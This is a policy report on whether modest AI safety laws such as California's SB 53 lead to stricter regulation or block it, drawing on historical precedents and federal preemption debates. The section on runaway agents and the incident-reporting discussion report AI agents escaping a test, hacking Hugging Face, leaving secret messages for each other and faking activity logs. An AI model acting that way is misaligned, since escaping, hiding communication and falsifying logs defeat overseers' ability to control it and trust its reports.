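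Taxes and spending are also easier to change than other parts of a statute, because the Senate can change them through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Republicans used it to remove the insurance penalty in 2017. A licensing requirement with little effect on the budget would generally not qualify, but Congress could use the procedure to cut money for the agency that issues the licences. That could weaken a licensing law more than a disclosure law, because a licensing office has to evaluate each model, while a company can publish a report without much help from the government.

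State legislatures don't face the U.S. Senate's 60-vote barrier. Colorado's needed only ordinary majorities to replace its act, and California's could amend SB 53 the same way. But if California voters pass a law by ballot initiative, the legislature cannot amend or repeal it without voters' approval, unless the initiative allows this. A strict initiative could therefore be harder to undo within California than a modest bill. Federal law could still preempt it, and its drafters would need to let regulators update technical definitions, since outdated ones would otherwise be hard to fix.

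### When the costs appear, and who owns the law

In the Medicare and Australian cases, people also noticed the costs before they saw much benefit. The Affordable Care Act mostly put the benefits first. From 2010 young adults could stay on their parents' insurance until they were 26, while the penalty for going uninsured, the least popular part of the law, did not begin until 2014. By then, people were already using the parts they liked.

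AI safety laws cannot easily copy this, because customers waiting for a model will notice a blocked release far more than a prevented accident. But the cost of a licence would fall on a few companies rather than on every household's electricity bill, so a popular backlash is less likely than in Australia unless the regulator withdraws a product that people already rely on. Checking models before release would usually avoid such withdrawals. Regulators could also make the benefits easier to see by publishing the dangerous faults that their tests found and developers fixed.

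Companies' expectations also affect the balance. In a project summary on Grantome, a research-grant database, Forrest Maltzman argues that companies will avoid investing in compliance if they expect Congress to rescind or revise a law. If developers doubted that a strict AI law would last, they could therefore put off building the safeguards it required, and would then have less invested in keeping the law. An early, fixed compliance deadline reduces this problem, but only if the standards are ready, as the European delay shows.

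Party ownership is harder to judge because it can make a law either easier or harder to repeal. A party that has fought a law for years has promised its voters a repeal, as Abbott had. But the party that passed it has a reputation to protect. Labor and the Greens blocked the first attempt to repeal Australia's carbon price in the Senate, and President Obama vetoed a repeal of most of the Affordable Care Act in January 2016. The Medicare expansion had support from both parties, but neither defended it once older voters turned against it.

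Ragusa and Birkhead's results suggest that the length of a party's absence from power also matters. If Democrats passed an AI law in 2027 and Republicans regained Congress two years later, Republicans would not have a decade's worth of Democratic laws to undo. They might still dislike the law, but President Trump would have had to sign it or let it pass. If he signed it and several Republicans voted for it, the next Republican majority would find it harder to claim that Democrats had imposed the law, however strict it was.

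## Do modest rules lead to stronger ones?

A law can last for decades and still protect people too little. Supporters of modest AI laws often reply that a first law makes a stricter one easier to pass. If so, SB 53 is worth more than its provisions alone. In ozone policy and American drug law, earlier rules did shape the stricter ones that followed, but scientific discoveries and disasters largely determined their timing. California's moves in 2026 look similar, although its strictest proposals are not yet law.

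### The ratchet in climate policy

A ratchet is a sequence in which each rule makes a stronger successor easier to pass and a retreat harder. For AI disclosure laws, the argument runs like this:

1. The first law produces information, so legislators learn which dangers are real and which companies handle them badly.
2. The next law then costs less. Officials already have staff, developers already have testing teams, and drafters can amend an existing text.
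3. Supporters gain strength, because auditors and officials now earn a living from the law, and companies that comply want their rivals bound too.
4. Retreat becomes costly, so the next debate is about what to add to the law instead of whether to have one.

Climate researchers have developed this argument most fully, because governments kept refusing to pass policies strong enough to meet their own goals. In *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (2012), Levin, Cashore and colleagues argued that governments put off costly action even when they know time is running out. They proposed judging a policy partly by what it leads to. A good first policy would be hard to reverse immediately, gain support among the people it already covered, and later attract new groups.

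In *Winning coalitions for climate policy*, Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues (2015) applied similar reasoning to carbon prices. They found that most places with a carbon price had first subsidised renewable power or required utilities to buy it. Those policies created wind and solar companies, which could then lobby against the fossil fuel industry.

*Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018), by Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, turned the idea into a method. A government first works out what stops it from adopting a stricter policy, such as the cost, the groups that would lose, weak institutions, or the fear that other countries will do nothing. It then picks an early policy that reduces that obstacle.

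California was one of their two main cases. In 2002 the state required utilities to get 20 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2017. Legislators later raised the target to 33 percent by 2020, then to 50 percent by 2030. In 2018 they raised it to 60 percent by 2030 and set a goal of entirely carbon-free electricity by 2045. Meanwhile the price of solar panels fell by more than 80 percent, partly because subsidies in Germany and elsewhere had created a large market for them.

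The order of events does not prove that the early policies caused the later ones. A government that cares about the climate will probably pass the easy policy first and the hard one later, whether or not the first helps the second pass.

AI disclosure laws also lack the feature that mattered most in these cases, which was money for a new industry. By Pahle and colleagues' method, SB 53 reduces one obstacle, weak institutions, by giving officials information and some practice. It does little about the cost to developers of withholding a model, or about the fear that China or another state will not follow. Audit requirements are more like the climate policies, since they bring money to a new industry and could make safety testing cheaper as auditors gain experience.

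### Small requests and large ones

Some people expect a ratchet for a simpler reason. Someone who agrees to a small request may become more willing to grant a large one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californians to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front gardens. Fewer than 17 percent of those who heard only this request agreed, compared with 76 percent of those whom the researchers had first asked to display a small sign about safe driving.

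Later experiments produced weaker results. In *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983), Beaman, Cole and colleagues combined results from 120 experimental groups and found that the effect was real but weak, and that nearly half of the studies had found no effect or the opposite one.

Even a strong effect would be weak evidence about legislatures. The usual explanation is that people who grant the small request start to see themselves as helpful. A legislature has no single self-image, and an election can replace many of its members between the two requests. Lobbyists can also press legislators to reject the second request, which nobody did to the homeowners in the experiments. Finally, a legislator can cite the first law as a reason not to pass another.

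California's legislators made the larger request first, sending Governor Newsom SB 1047. He vetoed it and later signed the smaller SB 53.

### The Montreal Protocol

International ozone policy is the most encouraging precedent, because governments went from agreeing to share research to agreeing to a near-total ban in about five years. In March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information but did not limit any chemical. In September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. In London in June 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and two years later brought the date forward to 1996.

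The protocol made its own tightening easier in several ways:

- It required governments to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using fresh scientific and technical assessments. In 1989 a panel of technical experts, many of them from companies that used CFCs, concluded that countries could cut use by at least 95 percent by 2000.
- It let a two-thirds majority of the parties tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, without each country having to ratify the change. The stricter CFC limits agreed in London took effect within nine months. Adding new chemicals required a full amendment, which took more than two years.
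- It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so leaving would have been expensive.
- It guaranteed a market for substitutes, which gave chemical companies a reason to develop them.

But much of the pressure came from discoveries that did not result from the treaty. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention. On 4 March 1988 the head of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a NASA-organised panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. Before the end of the month, with the protocol not yet in force, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

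The discoveries explain why governments wanted a ban, and the protocol helps to explain how they agreed on one so quickly. But the step from 1987 to 1990 offers little support to advocates of AI disclosure, because the 1987 protocol was already stringent by this report's definition, with binding limits and penalties for countries that did not join. The Vienna Convention is a closer match for SB 53. Negotiators built the protocol on it, but scientists reported the ozone hole between the two agreements, so we cannot tell how far negotiators would have got without that discovery.

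### American drug law

American drug law started with a modest rule. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false labels on medicines and required the labels to list certain dangerous ingredients, such as alcohol and opium. A company could still sell a new drug without testing it.

The agency that enforced the act, later renamed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), came to see the gaps in it. In 1933 its officials helped draft a stricter bill and put together an exhibition of products that had injured people but could not legally be removed from sale. This fits the ratchet argument, because the first law had created officials with evidence and a reason to ask for a stronger one. But Congress debated versions of the bill for five years without passing one.

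In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibiotic dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it. Congress passed a new law in June 1938, and a clause added after the deaths required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

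The next step took another 24 years. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices, and by the summer of 1962 his colleagues had weakened his bill. Then the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. That October, Congress unanimously passed a stronger bill that required companies to prove a drug was effective as well as safe.

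The 1938 law helped a great deal by giving Kelsey the power to hold up the drug, and her success was a good argument for giving the agency more authority. But thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and Congress used the scandal to require proof of effectiveness, which reformers already wanted for other reasons. A disaster can therefore help whichever bill is ready when it happens, including one that legislators have already rejected or weakened.

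In both cases, the earlier law also affected which response seemed obvious. Labelling rules already existed in 1937, so reformers could argue that labels were not enough. Without the 1906 law, Congress might have responded to the poisonings by passing a labelling law.

### California after SB 53

California's disclosure law, SB 53, was itself a step up from voluntary commitments. A California State Senate release described it as writing into law the safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. About a month after the law took effect, Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* reported a prediction by Wiener, who wrote the law, that the audit requirement could return under the next governor.

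| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| 7 July 2026 | Illinois adds yearly audits to the same template | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| 9 September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent verifiers and auditors | Law; the state must set up both schemes |
| 18 September 2026 | Newsom orders work on a kill switch and other changes | Binds state agencies but not developers |
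| 18 November 2026 | A state report proposes mandatory standards, emergency shutdown powers and limits on self-improving AI | Recommendations |

The September order is the clearest sign of escalation. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that it revived parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on at least four changes:

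- requiring large developers to host independent verifiers inside their labs for regular audits;
- having independent organisations verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which verifiers would test on an ongoing basis;
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

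Two of these build directly on SB 53. One would require outsiders to verify the safety frameworks that SB 53 makes developers write, and the other would widen a definition in the law. The kill switch comes from SB 1047. The on-site verifiers would come from the organisations that SB 813 lets the state certify. Legislators introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in early 2025, months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the disclosure law did not lead to either bill, though it gives future auditors something to check.

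The November report went further than the order. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) explains that the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting each large developer write its own. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

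The state would also gain power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 contained such a cap, but SB 53 required confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, which is where self-improvement would take place.

People who had worked on earlier, weaker measures helped write these proposals. One of the four outside experts who advised on the report, Rob Reich of Stanford, had been a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models only under voluntary agreements. Michael Chen, who contributed to the Carnegie study of SB 53 by Ziosi and others, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services. That office receives incident reports under the law and was consulted on the November proposals. Two people are not much evidence, but this is one way a modest rule could build capacity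 for a stricter one.

None of these proposals limits developers yet, and Newsom's successor will have to get them passed and defend them against the industry. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. The bills that state legislators introduced in December will test whether modest rules lead to a stronger law.

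### New capabilities and runaway agents

A rival explanation is that events led to the stronger rules. Anthropic's first Mythos model, which appeared in April 2026, was much better at hacking than earlier models. That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, they exploited a software flaw in June and July to reach the internet. The research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs.

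The timing fits this explanation well. In May 2026, before the hack, the Governor of California (2026) presented SB 53 as a success that other states had copied. Four months later, Newsom wanted to strengthen it. In his order, he cited as reasons attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and agents that had hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". The accompanying release, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026), named the Hugging Face attack. Neither document mentioned anything the state had learned from reports filed under SB 53.

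OpenAI also changed its position. It had opposed SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). On 22 August, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quoted the company as saying that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". Supporters of the ratchet expect companies to favour stronger rules once they have paid to comply with weaker ones, but OpenAI's own hack is a simpler explanation for this change. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also connected the request to the hack. Still, OpenAI asked California to amend an existing law, which is a smaller request than asking for a new one.

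Congress had passed no disclosure law for frontier AI, yet by December its members were proposing licensing, government evaluators inside companies and power to block releases. Alarming events can apparently produce strict proposals even where no modest law came first. But federal drafters had copied parts of California's SB 53, so that law may have helped too.

Illinois is the best evidence that modest rules lead to stronger ones. Its legislators could start from California's disclosure duties and add to them. The governor signed the audit requirement on 7 July, so the legislature must have passed it earlier, probably before anyone outside the companies knew about the hack. Mythos, which appeared in April, is harder to rule out as an influence. But California's law also led New York to weaken its own, so copying a law does not always lead to a stronger one.

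If OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and California had never passed SB 53, Newsom would still have had an alarmed public, two auditor bills and the shutdown clause from SB 1047. But legislators might have spent the autumn negotiating a first disclosure law, just as Congress might have settled for labels in 1938. This suggests that SB 53 saved California a step, and perhaps a year, once events had created demand for stricter rules, but probably did little to create that demand.

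### Did the disclosure law reveal the danger?

The case that modest rules lead to stricter ones would be much stronger if the incidents had come to light through SB 53, because legislators would then have acted on information they got from the first law.

OpenAI published its own account of the Hugging Face hack, and METR added an independent one. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. This gap came from the bargaining over the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers narrowed the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill at the time also covered potential harm. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

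SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers may not have covered the incident, even though OpenAI's agents had faked activity logs. The clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and the agents had started from an internal test. Whatever the state's reasoning, a law meant to produce evidence missed the incident that did most to change the plans of the bill's author and the governor.

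Europe's stricter law did no better at informing officials. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the hack was reportable under the AI Act, though similar incidents in future might not be. Yet the EU learned of the hack from a blog post, as Benifei complained.

California's attorney general has relied on older powers. State attorneys general could issue subpoenas long before SB 53, and he subpoenaed OpenAI after the incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

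SB 53 did help outsiders find a different kind of problem. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) described a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. This would have been only a broken promise under a purely voluntary system, but it may be a violation of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The complaint gives legislators concrete evidence about where the law is weak. That evidence appeared four days before Newsom's order, although the order does not mention it.

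The law's failure was also informative. In his release, Newsom proposed widening the incident definition to cover "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack". People had vaguely worried that the definition was too narrow, and the attack gave them a specific case it had missed. The 1937 poisonings exposed the labelling law's weakness in much the same way, when inspectors had to rely on the word "elixir".

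None of the incidents behind California's escalation appears to have become public because a disclosure law required it. Developers may have reported other incidents to the state without the public knowing, because SB 53 keeps individual reports confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of these reports in 2027. The summary may show whether officials learned of any dangers that companies had not already announced.

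## Do weak rules block stronger ones?

A weak law can make a stronger one harder to pass, though American drug law did grow from a labelling rule into a licensing system. This effect, called lock-in, can happen in three ways. A weak federal law can forbid states from going further. A small measure can make voters and legislators feel that someone has dealt with the problem. And companies or professions that do well under a weak law can fight attempts to strengthen it. The first matters most for AI at the moment, because Congress spent much of 2026 debating how much state law to override.

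### The cigarette warning

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer. That June the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, adopted a rule requiring every cigarette packet and advertisement to warn that smoking was dangerous and could cause death from cancer. Some states were considering warnings of their own.

The tobacco companies turned to Congress, which passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act in July 1965. The act required a milder warning on packets, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and didn't require any in advertisements. It also stopped the FTC and the states from requiring more. That restriction had no end date for packets, but it expired in July 1969 for advertisements.

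The expiry date gave regulators some leverage. In early 1969 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette advertising from radio and television, and the FTC revived its plan for warnings in advertisements. The companies needed a new law to protect them, but the one Congress passed in 1970 strengthened the packet warning and banned broadcast cigarette advertising from January 1971.

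But it also replaced the temporary limit on states with a broader, permanent one that barred them from restricting cigarette advertising for health reasons. In 2001 the Supreme Court relied on this limit to strike down Massachusetts rules against outdoor cigarette advertisements near schools and playgrounds. Congress gave states back part of the power to restrict advertising in 2009.

Federal law therefore blocked one kind of state rule for about forty years, but states could still tax cigarettes and ban smoking in restaurants and workplaces, and many did both. The share of American adults who smoked fell from 42 percent in 1965 to about 21 percent in 2009. Preemption did less damage than it might have because Congress had overridden only a narrow part of states' powers.

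### The Great American AI Act

The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026 contained a much broader three-year bar, covering any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the bill. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a minimum standard into a federal maximum.

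The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opposes this kind of bargain in general. It warns that weak regulation can legitimise what companies already do, and considers that outcome "as harmful as no regulation itself". Its example is a federal law that requires basic disclosures and stops states from adding stricter rules. This warning is fair if states would otherwise have acted, but if they would not have, even a weak federal law gives people some protection they would have lacked.

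Bullock, who judged that the draft would do more harm than good, objected that courts were likely to read it as overriding more than the three frontier safety laws. Some commentators thought it would override only those three, but Bullock expected courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down part of a California law that banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The sales ban in practice controlled how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law did not let states do.

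By the same reasoning, the draft might override a state rule about chatbots for children if a company could comply only by changing how it trained its model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law, including its ban on developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. The draft would probably also have overridden Colorado's new, lighter AI act, which the governor had signed only weeks earlier.

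Bullock was more worried about laws that states had not yet written. States have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has, and Bullock expected them to pass stronger ones between 2027 and 2029 as the risks became harder to deny. If Congress blocked those laws and then failed to update its own, it could lock in a framework that was good for 2026 but inadequate later. The three-year limit would help only if Congress let the block expire, and with cigarettes Congress replaced a temporary block on state rules with a permanent one.

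Bullock would accept a narrower exchange, which he calls "one-to-one" preemption. Congress would replace state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting with robust federal laws on the same subjects. States could still regulate everything else about AI development.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose existing state laws cut the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe by 5 percent, and a federal law would cut it by 10 percent but override state laws for three years. Suppose also that without the federal law, a state might pass a law that cut the risk by 30 percent from the second year.

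- Over three years, the federal law removes the equivalent of 0.30 years of risk (0.10 × 3).
- The existing state laws remove 0.15 (0.05 × 3).
- The stronger state law, if it passes, removes a further 0.50 (0.25 × 2).

The federal law is better only if the chance of a state passing the stronger law is below 30 percent, the point at which the two options are equal (0.15 + 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.30). These figures are invented, and someone who trusts state legislatures less will put the chance lower. But if the same federal law set only a minimum standard, it would be better than the existing state laws whatever the chance, because a state could still pass the stronger law.

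### From a ceiling to a floor

Over the next six months, the bill's preemption clause became much narrower.

| Proposal | Which state laws it would override | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Any law specifically regulating the development of AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting | No end date in the sponsors' summary |
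| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Not yet clear |

The July version came close to the exchange Bullock had proposed. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states would keep their generally applicable laws, protections for minors, and rules for people and companies that use AI. The summary named existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but the bill would have barred only "new" obligations. A court might therefore have left California's SB 53 in force while stopping the state from strengthening it.

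Two other provisions could have held back federal regulators. The bill made its emergency orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have protected companies from improvised measures like the Fable 5 export controls, but it also resembled the 1965 act's limits on the FTC. The new regulator could also have raised the thresholds for which developers the law covered, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If cheaper training methods let smaller companies build dangerous models, regulators might have needed Congress to pass a new law to cover those companies.

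On 19 November Trahan announced that the bill would change to "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws would survive if they protect people more than the federal bill does. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a law is more protective. For example, a state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but impose smaller fines. Congress could avoid much of the uncertainty by having courts compare the laws one duty at a time.

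By early December, none of the three main federal bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The Democrats' victory in November probably helped. But lawmakers could bring back an override to win Republican votes. In September, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led Senate talks on a bill that would override state AI laws, Stan reported.

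A floor also gives the industry less reason to support a federal law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants a single national standard. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from taxes on the growth it expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Advocates may therefore have to choose between a bill that avoids lock-in and one that can get 60 votes in the Senate. Even so, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Bullock's one-to-one exchange is a possible compromise, and an expiry date would make it safer.

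### When a small measure seems like enough

A weak law that doesn't forbid stronger ones can still block them by making people less interested in the problem. The best-known experimental evidence comes from climate policy. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments on whether an easy policy, a green energy "nudge", reduces support for a harder one, a carbon tax. The nudge would enrol households in green energy plans by default but let them opt out.

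Some participants could choose only whether to introduce the tax, while others could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Hagmann and colleagues found that far fewer people chose the tax when the nudge was available, even though they could have chosen both. Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the researchers worked, reports that only 55 percent of participants who were also offered the nudge supported the tax.

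The researchers then repeated the experiment with alumni of a public policy school and found the same effect. Most of those with policy experience wrongly believed that the nudge would cut emissions more than the tax would. Using these participants makes the result more relevant to legislation, because the people who advise legislators have similar training.

Hagmann and colleagues concluded that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. They tested this by telling participants how little the nudge would achieve and by making the tax seem less costly. The nudge then no longer reduced support for the tax, and support for the nudge did not fall. Advocates of a disclosure law can likewise say openly that the law cannot stop a dangerous release. They don't have to oppose the law to protect support for licensing.

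In 2017 the political scientist Seth Werfel found a similar effect in larger survey experiments in Japan, with more than 14,000 participants. He asked some of them to list the ways they had saved energy since the Fukushima nuclear accident. Those people were less willing than the others to support a tax increase on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger for people who had done more to save energy. They seemed to feel that their own efforts had made government action less necessary.

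Both studies measured opinions over a few minutes, not what happened after a government adopted the easy policy. A legislature that has passed a weak law will hear for years from advocates of a stronger one and will see whether the weak law works.

One example from California fits the theory. On 13 October 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI and adds some protections for minors. The same day, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using companion chatbots unless the chatbots met much stricter safety conditions. Signing the milder bill may have made the veto easier to defend, although Newsom also objected that AB 1064 could amount to a ban on minors using chatbots.

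SB 53 does not seem to have had the same effect. California's officials proposed much stricter rules within fourteen months of its signing, after the Hugging Face hack and other incidents. In a poll that Hashim and colleagues reported in December, voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Probably few voters have heard of SB 53, so it is unlikely to have reassured them. A law is more likely to create false comfort when it is well known and nothing alarming has happened for several years, neither of which was true of SB 53 in 2026.

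### Who profits from a partial reform

The political scientist Joel Hellman described a different obstacle in *Winners Take All* (1998), a study of post-communist countries moving to market economies. He found that people who gained from the early reforms were often a greater obstacle than those who lost, such as workers whose factories closed. Many economists had expected the losers to turn against reform.

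These winners profited from half-finished reforms. If a government freed foreign trade but kept the domestic price of oil low, for example, a well-connected trader could buy oil at home and sell it abroad at the world price. Bankers made money from distorted financial markets, and local officials protected monopolies from new competitors. None of them wanted communism back, but completing the reforms would have ended their profits. Hellman found that reform went further in countries where governments changed more often and ruled in broader coalitions, because a few winners could not control policy as easily.

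If this applied to AI, the large developers that support disclosure laws would defend those laws against repeal and fight anything stronger. Their record in 2026 only partly fits this prediction. OpenAI went from opposing SB 53 to asking California to strengthen it. Frontier developers have also agreed to hire outside safety auditors, and the White House has set a deadline of 31 December for doing so. Companies trying to stop reform at disclosure would likely have resisted audits.

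But developers concede little by accepting audits like Illinois's, because they can usually arrange to follow a plan they wrote themselves. A regulator that can block a model would be a harder test of what they will accept. Anthropic's draft federal bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although Anthropic has supported state laws that other companies opposed. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, when Congress was unlikely to require it soon.

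A more basic difference from Hellman's cases is that the oil traders profited from the half-finished reform itself, while AI developers earn almost nothing from a disclosure law. Developers benefit from the absence of strict rules, and would do so even without a disclosure law. SB 53 therefore gave them no new reason to oppose licensing, though it may give them a respectable alternative to propose instead.

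A federal ceiling would change this by protecting developers from stricter state laws. A company could then support basic disclosure mainly to keep that protection. The consumer group Public Citizen suspected this in June, when its *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Public Citizen opposed the bill, so its statement is weak evidence of what the companies wanted, but the group was right about what they stood to gain.

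Auditors may eventually fit Hellman's pattern better than developers do. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible. Firms that compete this way would lose business if Congress gave the work to government evaluators, as the SAFE AI draft would. They could therefore oppose efforts to strengthen a modest law as well as efforts to repeal it.

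This is only a prediction for now, because the AI auditing industry is still small, but its supporters already have views on how regulation should work. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, said that "a competitive market of independent verifiers" would succeed where fixed rules would not. Legislators could reduce the risk by charging developers a fee to pay auditors and having a regulator assign the auditors. Stricter audits would then give auditors more work without the risk of losing clients.

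### Forty years of the Toxic Substances Control Act

The clearest American example of a weak safety law that stayed weak is the Toxic Substances Control Act. Congress passed it in 1976 to let the Environmental Protection Agency control dangerous industrial chemicals. On paper the agency gained strong powers, including the power to ban a chemical, but the act made them very hard to use:

- It let companies go on selling about 62,000 chemicals that were already on the market, without requiring them to show that the chemicals were safe.
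- To order a company to test a chemical, the agency usually needed evidence that it might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it. Without tests, the agency often lacked that evidence.
- To restrict a chemical, the agency had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and that the restriction was the "least burdensome" way to deal with it.

This was hard even for asbestos, which causes cancer and a fatal lung disease. The agency spent ten years building its case and banned most asbestos products in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, mainly because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome alternatives. The agency did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same section until Congress changed the law in 2016. In the act's first four decades, the agency restricted only a handful of existing chemicals and ordered tests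 on about 200.

A law can block strong regulation without overriding any state. In this case, the main legal obstacle was the almost impossible burden of proof that Congress had placed on the federal agency. Preemption does not explain why the law stayed weak, because states could regulate a chemical as long as the agency had not done so, and since the agency rarely acted, they were mostly free to go further.

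When Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, it left the 1976 act alone, perhaps because some legislators assumed that the older law already gave regulators enough power over the chemicals themselves. But such false comfort cannot explain the whole delay. In 1994 the General Accounting Office, which investigates government programmes for Congress, reported that the act needed changing. Legislators who read the report knew about the act's faults, yet Congress took more than twenty years to fix them.

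The chemical industry's interests explain more. Manufacturers could sell thousands of untested chemicals while telling customers that a federal law regulated these products. They resisted major changes for decades, and the reform bills that Senator Frank Lautenberg began introducing in 2005 repeatedly failed. Unlike AI developers under SB 53, these companies benefited greatly from the weak law because it protected products they already sold.

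The industry changed its position when the weak federal law stopped protecting it. The European Union began requiring companies to provide safety data on chemicals in 2007, American states passed their own restrictions, and large retailers started to reject some ingredients. In 2009 its main trade association, the American Chemistry Council, called on Congress to modernise the act. The 2016 reform, which the House approved by 403 votes to 12, removed the "least burdensome" test and required the agency to review existing chemicals on a schedule.

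In return, the new law temporarily stops states from restricting certain chemicals while the agency studies them, and may override state restrictions after the agency decides. But states created the pressure for reform only because the 1976 act let them regulate chemicals themselves. If Congress had imposed a strict ceiling in 1976, the industry would have had much less reason to accept a stronger federal law. This is good evidence for keeping a floor in the FRONTIER Act, even if state laws achieve little by themselves.

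### Telling a blocking law from a stepping stone

Advocates can look for the same features in an AI bill before it passes. The most obvious is a provision that stops anyone else from doing more. California's SB 53, for example, bars cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The effect is minor, since the state legislature can still act and few cities would have tried. A federal ceiling would have a larger effect, because it would restrict the state legislatures that have passed most of the AI safety rules so far.

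If a bill includes a ceiling, advocates should check what happens when it expires. A fixed end date gives opponents of the weak law something to bargain with, as it did in 1969. But this works only if states are ready to act on that date, which they could prepare for by passing laws that take effect when federal preemption ends. Congress would then have to vote to keep the ceiling, and companies that wanted it extended would have a reason to offer concessions.

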